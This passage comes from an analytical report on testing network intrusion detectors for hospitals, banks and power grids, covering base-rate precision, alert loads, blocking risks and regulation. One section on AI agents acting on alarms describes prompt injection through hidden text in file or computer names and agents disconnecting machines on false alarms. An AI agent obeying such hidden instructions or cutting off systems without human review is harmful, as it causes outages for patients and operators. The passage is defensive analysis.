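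The recordings are partly to blame. A single half hour of normal operation includes no change from morning to evening and no passing weather, so nearly anything afterwards is new to the detector. The team kept the runs short so that each effect would be easy to trace to its cause. The published scores also pool all six attacks, so they don't show whether any detector caught the false prices.

### Tests on data from working plants

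There is little published evidence from working plants. Only 15.7% of the datasets that Kampourakis and colleagues reviewed come from real operations, and operators can rarely stage attacks to measure recall because the equipment runs around the clock. Field experience is also limited. Sobonski and Roedig (2024) write in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* that anomaly detection is not yet widely used to protect industrial control systems.

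Schuster and König trained a detector on normal traffic alone. It read the raw bytes of each packet without decoding the protocol, and they ran all their experiments on traffic from three working critical infrastructure sites as well as four public datasets. Their comparison of 27 earlier traffic-based detectors lists real-world recordings for 13, so testing on real traffic is less rare than the focus on public datasets suggests. However, operators seldom release the recordings, so other researchers usually cannot check the results.

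The most careful comparison between a simulator and a real facility uses process readings, not network traffic. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) ran 11 detectors on recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a research test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 measurement channels. Blakely added the same artificial disturbances to both recordings, such as a slowly drifting sensor or small false changes to a setting, and scaled each one to the instrument's normal range. Each detector was allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

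On the simulator, the best of four older statistical methods flagged every altered reading for six of the seven shared disturbances. On the sodium loop, the best of them did so for five, and detection of the sixth, a false oscillation in the flow, fell from 100% to 6%. Detection rates fell much further for the two neural networks. The better of them caught 90% and 100% of the altered readings for two disturbances on the simulator, but neither caught more than 12% for any disturbance on the loop. No method caught replayed old readings in either place, which is worrying because an intruder can similarly hide a command behind a normal-looking trend.

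The detectors' ranking carried over better than their scores, though about a fifth of the pairs changed places. Blakely cautions that the drop may not come from simulation itself, because the two processes differ in other ways besides one being real. The loop ran in a steady state in 96.4% of the labelled segments and never started up or shut down, so the test does not cover the conditions where false alarms are most likely. Blakely also set the alarm thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the allowance of three alarms a day may be optimistic.

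### What these results establish for a substation

A power company can learn from a simulated grid whether an attack leaves any trace in the measurements it already collects. After Wagner and colleagues removed the effects of maintenance, SIMPLE found 16 of 18 attacks using only limits on each reading. Whether an attack leaves a trace depends mostly on how power flows through a grid, so the result should hold in a real substation that reports similar values about as often. The recall figure does not carry over, because the testers chose the size of each attack, and a voltage reading 37% too high is easier to catch than one 3% too high.

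Poor laboratory results also matter, but the buyer should first check how much normal operation the detector trained on. A detector that raises alarms almost constantly after training on half an hour of data may just need more data. If it still does so after training on months of recordings from the company's own control centre, the buyer would have a reason to drop it.

The false positive rate has to be measured on the site's own traffic, as at a hospital. A power company can copy its unencrypted IEC 104 messages at the control centre without touching any equipment, but the recording must be long enough to include switching, repairs and different weather. Neither Sherlock nor Data4Cyber can replace this recording. Sherlock also leaves out protective relays, which automatically open a breaker within a fraction of a second, and Wattson skips the transitions they respond to. Detectors for attacks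 on these relays therefore have to be tested on physical equipment.

To measure recall, a company could model its own grid in Wattson, which is open source, and hire testers to attack the model. The testers would have to write their own attacks, because Bader and colleagues withheld their attack library for safety reasons. The company should not train a detector on a mix of simulated attacks and real normal traffic, since the detector could learn to recognise the simulator rather than the attacks.

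## Estimating alarms at the real attack share

A site can estimate its daily false alarms from a detector's false positive rate on its own traffic. To estimate how many alarms will be real, it also needs the attack share, which public datasets don't reliably indicate. Attacks make up 97% of CICIoMT2024, 7% to 11% of the natural samples that Hakim and colleagues used, and fewer than one in a million events in the Los Alamos recording of a working network.

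### From recall to precision

Take a day with N flows, an attack share s, and a detector with recall r and false positive rate f. The network carries N × s attack flows, and the detector flags N × s × r of them. It also flags N × (1 − s) × f harmless flows. Precision is the real alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = r × s ÷ (r × s + f × (1 − s))

With 90% recall, a 2% false positive rate and one attack flow in a thousand, precision is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.01998), or 4.3%.

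The number of real alarms for each false one is (r ÷ f) × (s ÷ (1 − s)), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and s is the attack share. Only r ÷ f depends on the detector. Raising recall from 90% to 100% raises the ratio by a ninth, while halving the false positive rate doubles it. The table gives the precision of a detector with 90% recall.

| Attack share | False positive rate 2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
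|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 31% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.002% | 0.09% | 1.8% | 64% |

The share in the last row comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which brought this argument to the field. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day and face two attempted intrusions, each leaving ten records, so 20 records in a million come from attacks. Even with perfect recall, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real.

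Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch half of the attacks, and believed that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms soon ignores them all, even with time to check each one. Axelsson admitted that the attack share was a guess, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of guesses. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) still treats it as the result that later work on alarm overload responds to.

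### A live test of two detectors

In *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets*, Tory and Hasan support their dataset scores with a live test of two random forests. One was trained on NSL-KDD, the lowest-scored dataset, and the other on CIC-UNSW-NB15, the highest-scored. Both used the same fields from the log of Zeek, a free monitoring program that writes one line per connection. Each raised an alarm when it calculated the probability of an attack as 0.50 or more.

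The attacks were six runs of Nmap, a common scanning program: an ordinary port scan, a slow scan with fragmented packets meant to avoid detection, a sweep for live machines, a scan of UDP ports, a check of software versions, and an aggressive scan that combines several methods. Each run had 30 seconds of scanning between two stretches of normal web, name-lookup and remote-login traffic, each 30 to 60 seconds long. The labels came from these time windows.

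| | Trained on NSL-KDD | Trained on CIC-UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Flows flagged, of 232,905 | 49,993 | 158,526 |
| Recall | 0.443 | 1.000 |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.712 |
| False positive rate | 0, as far as the rounded precision shows | 0.380 |
| F1 | 0.614 | 0.832 |

These figures imply about 113,000 attack flows and 120,000 harmless ones, an attack share of 48%. Tory and Hasan conclude that CIC-UNSW-NB15 is the better training set, as their scores had predicted, because the detector trained on it had higher recall and F1. But F1 is a poor basis for the comparison, since a detector that flagged every flow would score 0.65 on this traffic, above the NSL-KDD detector's 0.61.

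### The same detectors on a million flows a day

A million flows a day is a realistic load. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) describes a commercial security operations centre, a team that watches other organisations' networks for signs of attack. The team sees 1 to 10 million connections a day from 100,000 to 200,000 addresses. Suppose one flow in a thousand belongs to an attack, which is fifty times Axelsson's share.

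The CIC-UNSW-NB15 detector would flag all 1,000 attack flows and about 380,000 (38%) of the 999,000 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 71% to 0.26%. The NSL-KDD detector would flag 443 attack flows. Its false alarms are harder to estimate because it raised none in a short test but will still raise some eventually.

When a detector raises no false alarms in a test, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high its false alarm rate could still be. If the detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless flows, the chance that it flags none of n independent flows is (1 − p) to the power n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. So after n harmless flows without a false alarm, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed at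 surgeons, credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 to warn against calling an operation safe because nobody in a small series of patients had been harmed.

For 120,000 harmless flows, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 0.0025%, or at most about 25 false alarms a day on the larger network. At least 95% of the NSL-KDD detector's alarms would then be real.

That limit is too optimistic. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability, and network flows meet neither condition. One web page can open dozens of nearly identical connections, and a detector that passes one will pass them all. The harmless traffic also came from at most 12 minutes of three kinds of activity, with no nightly backup or software update. If the 120,000 flows carried only as much information as 1,000 independent ones,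 the limit would be 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day. Rounding adds some doubt too, because a precision printed as 1.000 could hide four false alarms in each run, or about 200 a day on the larger network.

All of these figures are far below 380,000. At a realistic attack share, a security team could use only one of the two detectors, the one trained on the lowest-scored dataset.

### Weak support for the dataset ranking

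Tory and Hasan chose the six scans to represent attacks on banks, but attackers scan networks in every sector, so the test could equally represent attacks on a hospital or a ministry. Their analysis of finance gives most weight to malicious files and phishing attachments, which the test left out. At best, the test shows that one dataset prepares a detector better for scans.

Even that is doubtful, because the results barely change between very different scans. The NSL-KDD detector flagged between 8,330 and 8,335 flows in every run, and each run had between about 18,600 and 19,100 flows labelled as attacks. The slow scan should have produced far fewer. According to Nmap's manual, the speed setting that Tory and Hasan list makes Nmap wait at least 0.4 seconds between probes, which allows about 75 probes in 30 seconds. Unless they ran the scan differently, nearly all the flows labelled as attacks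 in that run came from something else. A block of traffic common to all six runs would explain the pattern, and the runs would then be closer to one run repeated than to six separate tests.

The harmless traffic looks odd too. Each run contains about 20,000 harmless flows from one to two minutes of normal activity. At that rate, a network would carry at least 14 million flows a day, more than the whole security centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied. The testbed may have generated traffic very fast, or some of the scan traffic may have fallen outside its marked window and been counted as harmless. In the second case, the detector's 38% false positive rate is an overestimate.

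Tory and Hasan tuned neither threshold, which matters more for the ranking than anything else in the design. Raising the threshold makes a detector flag fewer attacks and fewer harmless flows. The test measured each detector at only one threshold, so it doesn't show whether the CIC-UNSW-NB15 detector, at a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms, would have caught 80% of the attack flows or 20%. A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same false positive rate and then compare recall. Tory and Hasan accept that calibration could reduce the false alarms and call their results a conservative baseline, but they still attribute the gap to the choice of dataset.

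### How many alarms security teams handle

According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the Ponemon Institute found that security teams average seven staff and 4,330 alerts a day, and investigate 37% of the alerts. Techzine reports a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 professionals, in which the daily number fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025 and 63% went unaddressed. Both surveys have a commercial interest behind them, since Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon report, sells software for handling alerts, and Vectra AI sells threat detection.

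*From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports a much lower figure, about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest, and notes that no standard benchmark exists. Much of the difference probably comes from what people count. At the security centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), software reduces thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds by filtering them and removing duplicates.

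The time each alert takes suggests that the lower counts are closer to the number people examine. In Ponemon's figures, seven people investigate about 1,600 alerts a day, which allows about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* cites another vendor's survey in which the average investigation takes 75 minutes, and SecurityBrief gives 20 minutes for dismissing one junk alert. Most of the 1,600 alerts can therefore have been looked at only briefly. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts.

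At 20 minutes each, 25 false alarms take one person a little over eight hours, and 380,000 would take almost 16,000 people. A hospital with one analyst on duty could barely handle the better detector's alarms, and only if no other tool raised alerts. Network traffic is one of several sources of alerts. In *SherAgent*, 80% of the alerts that needed investigation came from cloud systems.

In a survey reported by Expert Insights, two in five respondents had disabled a detection rule, or considered doing so, because of the number of alerts. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) lists false positives as the leading operational burden.

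Software now does some of this reading. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of security centres use AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The precision formula also applies to these tools. If a tool dismisses 99% of the 380,000 false alarms and keeps 90% of the 1,000 real ones, analysts still receive 3,800 false alarms and 900 real ones, a precision of 19%.

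Measurements from real alert logs are rarer than surveys, and figures for a single sector are rarer still. The most complete measurements are in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues, which analyses 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre. The alerts date from 2018 to 2022, so they are a better guide to the mix of alerts than to today's volume. The centre averaged 134,000 alerts a day until 2020, and 25,000 after it improved its rules and began to block some sources automatically. Blocking left about 13,800 of those a day for a team of nine.

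Yang and colleagues also classified the 14.4 million later alerts by cause. Successful attacks caused 0.01% and failed attempts 27%. Another 49% were what they call benign triggers, alerts that correctly matched a rule but had an acceptable explanation, such as a scan by a security company. The cause of the remaining 24% is unknown. The system's precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, 27% if failed attempts count too, and 76% if benign triggers are also included. A vendor's precision figure means little unless the vendor states which definition it uses.

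Benign triggers are a particular problem for a detector that looks for scans, because many organisations scan their own networks for weaknesses. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts reviewed six cases from their own security centre, one of which was a scan by an internal server. They judged correctly whether an alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Because analysts make mistakes when they check alarms by hand, they will also dismiss some real ones.

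The supercomputing centre keeps much of its network open to researchers anywhere in the world, unlike a hospital or a bank. The two customers in Teuwen and Zambon are a large educational institution and an IT services company. A hospital, bank, ministry or power company should therefore start from its own count of alerts.

### Counting incidents instead of flows

Analysts investigate a scan as a whole, so they want one alarm for it rather than one for each flow, and many tools already group alerts this way. In Moosmann and colleagues' paper, the internal server's scan produced 2,034 logged events but only 15 alerts. When Yang and colleagues expanded each scan alert into one for every machine scanned, their total rose from 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million.

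Grouping flows by incident changes recall, because a detector catches an incident if it flags any part of it. Both of Tory and Hasan's detectors flagged thousands of flows in each of the six runs, so each caught all six scans, and the recall advantage that made CIC-UNSW-NB15 look better disappears. Six scans are also weak evidence, since a detector that misses 39% of scans would still catch all six 5% of the time.

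Precision can change even more. Suppose the million flows come from 2,000 machines, all 1,000 attack flows belong to one scan, and the software raises one alarm per machine per day.

| | Trained on NSL-KDD | Trained on CIC-UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Real and false alarms, by flow | 443 and at most about 25 | 1,000 and about 380,000 |
| Precision by flow | at least 95% | 0.26% |
| Real and false alarms, by machine | 1 and at most about 25 | 1 and up to 1,999 |
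| Precision by machine | at least 4% | as low as 0.05% |

Grouping lowers the NSL-KDD detector's worst-case precision from 95% to 4%, although the detector flags exactly the same flows. Grouping merges 443 real alarms into one but cannot merge false alarms that come from 25 different machines. If the false alarms all came from one backup server, they would also merge into one, and precision would be 50%. For the CIC-UNSW-NB15 detector, grouping cuts the number of alarms to about 2,000, but nearly every machine would have one every day, so the alarms would not help anyone find the scan.

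In real logs, too, one intrusion can produce most of the alerts. In November 2021 an intruder entered the supercomputing centre through a database account that had no password, then used the machine to scan others and guess passwords, which set off 1,101 alerts. Yang and colleagues count 1,114 alerts from successful attacks over about 19 months, so this one incident seems to account for almost all of them. Recall calculated over alerts or flows therefore mostly measures detection of the noisiest intrusion. Of the 11 successful attacks they could match with the alert logs, four could not be detected from network alerts. A quiet attack, such as a single stop command to a controller, produces only one message to flag, so grouping does not help.

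Incidents are also much rarer than alerts. Teuwen and Zambon counted 42 incidents at their two customers in 390 days, against about 30 million alerts. Analysts saw fewer alerts than that, because the total includes alerts from rules that the security centre had switched off for being too noisy. But with one incident every nine days, a detector that raised just one false alarm a day would still have about nine false alarms in every ten.

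A site can run the calculation backwards to find the false positive rate it needs. Suppose a hospital's team can spare two hours a day for the new detector, enough for six alarms at 20 minutes each. If the hospital sees a million flows a day and the detector raises an alarm for every flagged flow, its false positive rate can be at most 6 in a million. By the rule of three, the hospital would need 500,000 independent harmless flows without a false alarm to be confident of that. A recorded week contains seven million flows, but flows from the same day may not be independent, so the hospital should check the number of alarms on each day as well as the total. Six days with two alarms each and one day with 90 would suggest that the detector mistakes a weekly job, such as a backup, for an attack.

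## Judging the harm from missed attacks and false alarms

The number of alarms a detector raises measures the work it creates, but not the harm its mistakes do. A missed attack lets the intruder continue, while the harm from a false alarm depends on the response, which may use 20 minutes of an analyst's time or take a hospital system offline.

### Consequences in each sector

In hospitals, a missed intrusion can delay care. After a ransomware attack in 2021, Irish hospitals went back to paper, cancelled appointments and needed about four months to restore their systems. In June 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. One of them, King's College Hospital, later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed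 to a patient's death. The hospitals' own intrusion detection systems could not have picked up the attack because the gang was in Synnovis's network.

A hospital that rebuilds its encrypted systems still cannot take back exposed records. In 2020 a criminal emailed individual patients of the Finnish company Vastaamo to demand money, after copying the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients.

Precautions also disrupt care. The WannaCry ransomware affected at least 80 health service trusts in England in May 2017, but the National Audit Office found that more than half of them were not infected. Some of the uninfected trusts had shut down their email and other systems to be safe.

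A missed attack on a bank can lead to stolen money, as in the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, or to frozen payments. In July 2024 ransomware hit C-Edge, which supplies banking technology to about 300 small Indian banks. India's payments corporation cut C-Edge off from the national payment systems to contain the attack, and the banks' customers lost access to those systems for about a day. A false alarm that led to the same response would have frozen the same payments.

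When public bodies miss an attack, intruders can take records that people cannot replace. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management found that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people, including details of their relatives, finances and foreign contacts. A false alarm led officials to take Australia's 2016 census website offline for nearly two days. The site was already struggling with small floods of traffic and a failed router when monitoring appeared to show a large outgoing transfer of data. Officials feared a theft, but no data had left.

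In the energy sector, the Ukrainian outage of 2015 lasted up to six hours, and crews ended it by driving to substations and closing breakers by hand. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast, shut its line for five days in May 2021 after ransomware reached its office network and managers could not be sure that the pipeline's controls were safe. A sensor inside the control network could have helped them, but only if they had good reason to trust it when it raised no alarm.

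A better detector would prevent only part of this harm, because somebody also has to act on the alarm in time. In the attack on Ireland's health service, security software flagged the intruders but nobody investigated. Suppose an attack would cost a hospital €20 million. The detector flags 80% of such attacks, staff act in time on half of those, and acting in time halves the damage. On average, the detector saves 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the cost, or €4 million. Raising recall to 99% would save about another €1 million, while getting staff to act in time on every alarm would save another €4 million.

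### Detectors that listen and detectors that block

A listening detector reads a copy of the traffic, so the original messages arrive whether or not it raises an alarm. A blocking detector sits in the path of the traffic and drops what it classifies as hostile, or instructs a firewall to do so. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory rules for the grid. Its *Technical Rationale* (2025), a non-binding commentary on a monitoring standard, describes monitoring inside control networks as usually passive and says many products are designed that way so that they almost never disturb operations. Passive monitoring still has drawbacks, because installing a device that copies traffic from a cable usually requires an outage, and a switch set to copy its own traffic loses a few packets.

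Blocking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it does. If p is precision, B the harm avoided by blocking a real attack and C the harm from blocking harmless traffic, blocking is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, so the break-even precision is C ÷ (B + C). Suppose stopping a real attack saves €20,000 on average. Cutting off a harmless office laptop costs €200 in lost work, so the break-even precision is about 1%. Cutting off the gateway that carries alarms from bedside monitors to the nurses' station might do €20,000 of harm, which raises it to 50%. At the 4.3% precision of the earlier example, blocking would be worthwhile for the laptop but not for the gateway. These figures are invented, and money is a poor measure of harm to a patient whose falling oxygen level nobody notices, but the gateway would still need the higher precision with other figures, as long as cutting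 it off does more harm than cutting off the laptop.

The hospital traffic that a detector is most likely to misclassify, such as a large image transfer, may also be urgent. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm if the detector only raises alarms, but a detector that blocks traffic can keep a stroke patient's brain scan from reaching the specialist. A similar error disrupted hospitals in April 2010, when an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a core Windows file as a virus and disabled computers around the world. Hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients who didn't have serious injuries.

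### Four milliseconds in a substation

When a short circuit occurs on a power line, a protective relay detects it and sends a GOOSE message that orders a breaker to open. According to *Mind the Gap*, the standard IEC 61850-5 limits such messages to 4 milliseconds from end to end. Suppose the relay and the breaker's controller each need 1.5 milliseconds to process the message. That leaves 1 millisecond for the network, and a blocking detector must reach its decision within that time. A detector that usually takes 0.3 milliseconds, but takes 6 milliseconds for one message in 10,000, would sometimes break the limit despite its fast average.

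Wrongly blocking a GOOSE message that tells a breaker to open is worse than delaying it. Relays repeat the message several times in quick succession, so the breaker still opens if one copy is lost, but a detector that has classed the message as hostile will probably drop the repeats too. An anomaly detector trained on normal operation is also most likely to raise a false alarm during a fault, when the message must get through, because faults are rare and bring bursts of messages and abnormal currents and voltages. If the breaker stays closed, backup relays clear the fault later and usually disconnect a larger part of the grid.

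Detectors next to the equipment must inspect traffic within the latency limits only if they block it. *Mind the Gap* concludes that detectors placed there must meet those limits, but it also describes sensors that read copies of the traffic. These sensors have to keep up with the volume of traffic, which the paper puts at a gigabit per second or more, but they can take a minute to decide without delaying anything.

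A sensor that only listens cannot stop a forged order to open a breaker. The breaker opens at once, while in tests on Sherlock's simulated grid the more successful detectors took more than a minute on average to raise an alarm. The alarm can still help operators find the compromised device before it opens other breakers. A detector that reads ordinary flow records may miss the forged order, because GOOSE messages travel directly over Ethernet, without the IP addresses that flow software uses to build its records. NERC notes that products differ in how much of this traffic their flow exports capture.

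A substation can block traffic more safely with fixed rules than with a learned model. NERC mentions centrally controlled, software-based network switches that can refuse any traffic the company has not authorised, though few companies use them yet. A fixed rule handles the same traffic the same way every time, and engineers can test it against every protective message before they switch it on.

### AI agents that act on alarms

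An AI agent is software that processes data, makes decisions and acts on them without waiting for a person. A team with too many alarms may want to hand them to an agent, but if the detector is poor, the agent can cause outages by acting on false alarms.

On a network of 2,000 machines, the detector trained on CIC-UNSW-NB15 could raise a false alarm for nearly every machine each day. An agent that disconnected each flagged machine would shut down almost the whole network within a day. If the agent examined each machine first and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, it would disconnect about 20 harmless machines a day and at most one that was under attack. The error rate may be higher than 1% if the agent sees only the flow records that misled the detector.

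An intruder could also exploit the agent by sending traffic that appears to come from the staff login server. This might trick the agent into disconnecting that server and locking everyone out. If the agent is built on a language model, the intruder can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent reads, such as the name of a file or a computer.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, lists prompt injection as a risk. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology environments. Since nobody can review a message in 4 milliseconds,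 this advice effectively rules out letting AI block protective messages. It leaves room for an agent that collects evidence for an analyst, or one that disconnects an office laptop that staff can reconnect in minutes.

### False assurance

A detector can do harm even without missed attacks or false alarms if its benchmark score leads managers to drop a measure that would have protected them better. For example, they might drop segmentation, which divides a network into zones so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others.

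Suppose the €20 million attack has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is €2 million a year. Segmentation would cost €400,000 a year and halve the loss that remains after detection. A manager who reads "99% detection" as "99% of the harm prevented" expects a remaining loss of €20,000 a year. Segmentation seems to save only €10,000 of that, so the manager cancels it. If the detector actually prevents 20% of the harm, the remaining loss is €1.6 million a year, and segmentation would have saved €800,000, twice its cost.

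The evidence that organisations make this mistake is indirect. CISA warns, without giving examples, that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Losing those skills matters for the grid, because Ukrainian crews needed them to restore power in 2015.

There is better evidence that companies treat security measures as substitutes for one another. NERC's drafters at first excluded systems that control electronic and physical access from the monitoring standard unless they were inside the protected network. One reason was that there might be more cost-effective ways to protect the grid. NERC's worked example also excludes the switch for one group of devices from monitoring, partly because other software already collects those devices' logs. This reasoning is sound when the other measure works as well as its owner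 believes, but a benchmark score is weak evidence that it does.

CISA advises companies to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before turning to a more complex AI system. At the Polish wind and solar farms, a second login factor and new passwords would have made the attack much harder, whatever the detector's recall.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules in force or pending in late 2026 sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. The rules differ in how close they come to requiring evidence that a detector works where it is deployed.

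| Rule | Who it covers | Legal force | Evidence from the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-015 | Operators of the main North American grid | Binding, enforceable from October 2028 | Documents that a detection method exists |
| NIS2 | Larger EU organisations in energy, health, government and other sectors | Binding through national laws | Procedures to assess whether security measures work |
| DORA | EU banks, insurers and other financial firms | Binding since January 2025 | Regular tests of detection, with no pass mark |
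| FDA guidance | Makers of medical devices sold in the US | Advice, partly backed by statute | Tests of the device, not of the hospital's network |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | High-risk duties for infrastructure from December 2027 | None for tools used solely for cybersecurity |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Operators of critical infrastructure | Voluntary | Testing and comparison of false alarms with real ones |

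NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires grid companies to collect traffic inside the protected networks of their more important control systems, and to have methods for detecting and evaluating anomalous activity. Its examples of evidence are all documents, such as configuration settings or records of detected events. A detector that raised only false alarms would produce many such records, and a company does not break the rule if its detection method fails.

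The US energy regulator FERC had seemed to want more. Its order approving the standard, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), refers back to an instruction that companies should be able to identify anomalous activity "with a high level of confidence". But under that instruction companies may choose their own method, provided they log traffic, keep logs good enough for an investigation, and protect them from tampering. None of these conditions concerns the share of attacks detected.

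According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), FERC approved a wider version of the CIP-015 standard on 10 August 2026. The original becomes enforceable at control centres on 1 October 2028. The wider version replaces it a year later and also covers systems that control electronic and physical access, with the last deadlines in October 2031. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, reports that only 46% of the sites it assessed had adequate network monitoring.

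Both versions leave out sites that NERC rates as low impact, which would probably include most wind and solar farms of the size attacked in Poland. NERC also accepts in its commentary that companies may suppress alerts during maintenance, such as work on a turbine, to avoid false alarms. That is reasonable on most days, but contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller Polish plant when the sabotage began, and a company that had suppressed its alerts then would have missed the attack.

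The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations to manage cyber risks in proportion to their size and exposure, to have procedures for assessing whether their measures are effective, and to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A hospital could meet the assessment requirement by testing its detector, but the directive doesn't specify that test. The detailed EU rules for certain digital companies, including those that monitor other organisations' networks, also require monitoring that minimises false positives and false negatives but, like the directive, set no figures for these errors.

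DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, comes closest to the duty a buyer might want. Article 10 requires financial firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, and to test all of them regularly. Larger firms that the authorities select must also let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems, normally at least every three years. These tests give evidence about detection at the firm itself, but they cover only a few attack scenarios, and a firm can complete the process without anyone having measured its detector's false positive rate.

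In its guidance on cybersecurity in applications for approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that medical devices detect and log security events, and that their makers submit security test results. By law, makers of connected devices must also plan how they will find and fix flaws after sale. Neither the guidance nor this legal requirement applies to a detector that a hospital buys for its own network.

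### The cybersecurity exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Under Recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) take the same position and list a system that monitors energy networks for cyberattacks as an example that is not high-risk.

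The same examples treat AI that looks for anomalies in grid operating data as part of the category if it supports decisions about functions such as load distribution or shutdown. A process-aware detector could be inside or outside the category, because it reads voltages and breaker states in order to find attackers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider's stated purpose determines whether a system is in the category. A vendor could therefore sell nearly the same software as a security tool, outside the strict rules, or as a grid monitor, within them. The amendment also aims to limit the category to systems that could harm people or property. A detector that blocks protective messages could cause such harm, but its stated purpose would probably still keep it out.

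The category applies only where the state has designated the operator as a critical entity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The amendment also delayed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

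The exemption removes a rule that would be useful to buyers. Article 10 of the Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to reflect the setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose demands. Makers of network intrusion detectors don't have to meet this requirement, which is close to requiring that a dataset match the hospital or substation where the detector will run.

### The case for and against a duty to test

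The joint guidance from CISA and its partners comes closest to covering the questions a buyer should ask. It recommends testing AI on separate equipment before using it in production, understanding when the system fails, and comparing expected false positives with the base rate of true positives. The guidance is voluntary, and its example of a hypothetical purchase sets numerical targets for downtime and maintenance costs but requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare". Several companies that sell detection products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the guidance.

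The main argument for a legal duty is that patients and electricity customers bear much of the harm from a bad detector but have no say in choosing it. The courts may give them little help afterwards. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* notes that damage to a grid from a malfunctioning AI system can fall outside the EU's product liability rules, which leaves claimants to rely on differing national laws. Benchmark scores are also such poor evidence that a buyer who relies on them has hardly tested the product.

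However, NERC's drafters considered it unworkable to set detailed data-collection requirements for every kind of network and technology, and a detailed test of detectors would face the same difficulty. Staged attacks can endanger a working hospital ward or plant. Vendors would tune their products to any fixed test, and attackers could learn which techniques it left out. The test might also lead a small hospital with no monitoring to put off buying any, which would be worse than having an imperfect sensor.

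These objections are strong against a national pass mark or compulsory attacks on live equipment. They are much weaker against a duty to measure a detector's false positive rate on the site's own traffic and to record which attacks from the threat profile have been tested, and where. The site already has the traffic, and testers can run the attacks on a separate network. The law would have to require both records, because a detector that never raises an alarm has a false positive rate of zero even though it misses every attack. A stricter duty makes sense for detectors that block traffic, since a false alarm can cut off a patient's monitor or a protective relay before anyone has looked at it.

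## Deciding whether to deploy, adapt or reject a detector

Few rules require a hospital or power company to show that a detector works on its own network, so the buyer must decide how well it has to perform. The procedure has seven steps: question the supplier, record local traffic, run the detector silently, stage attacks, set the alarm threshold, deploy for listening only, and retest after changes. At each step the buyer can continue, try to adapt the detector, or stop. The cheapest steps come first, so the buyer can often reject a poor detector before paying testers.

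### Questions for the supplier

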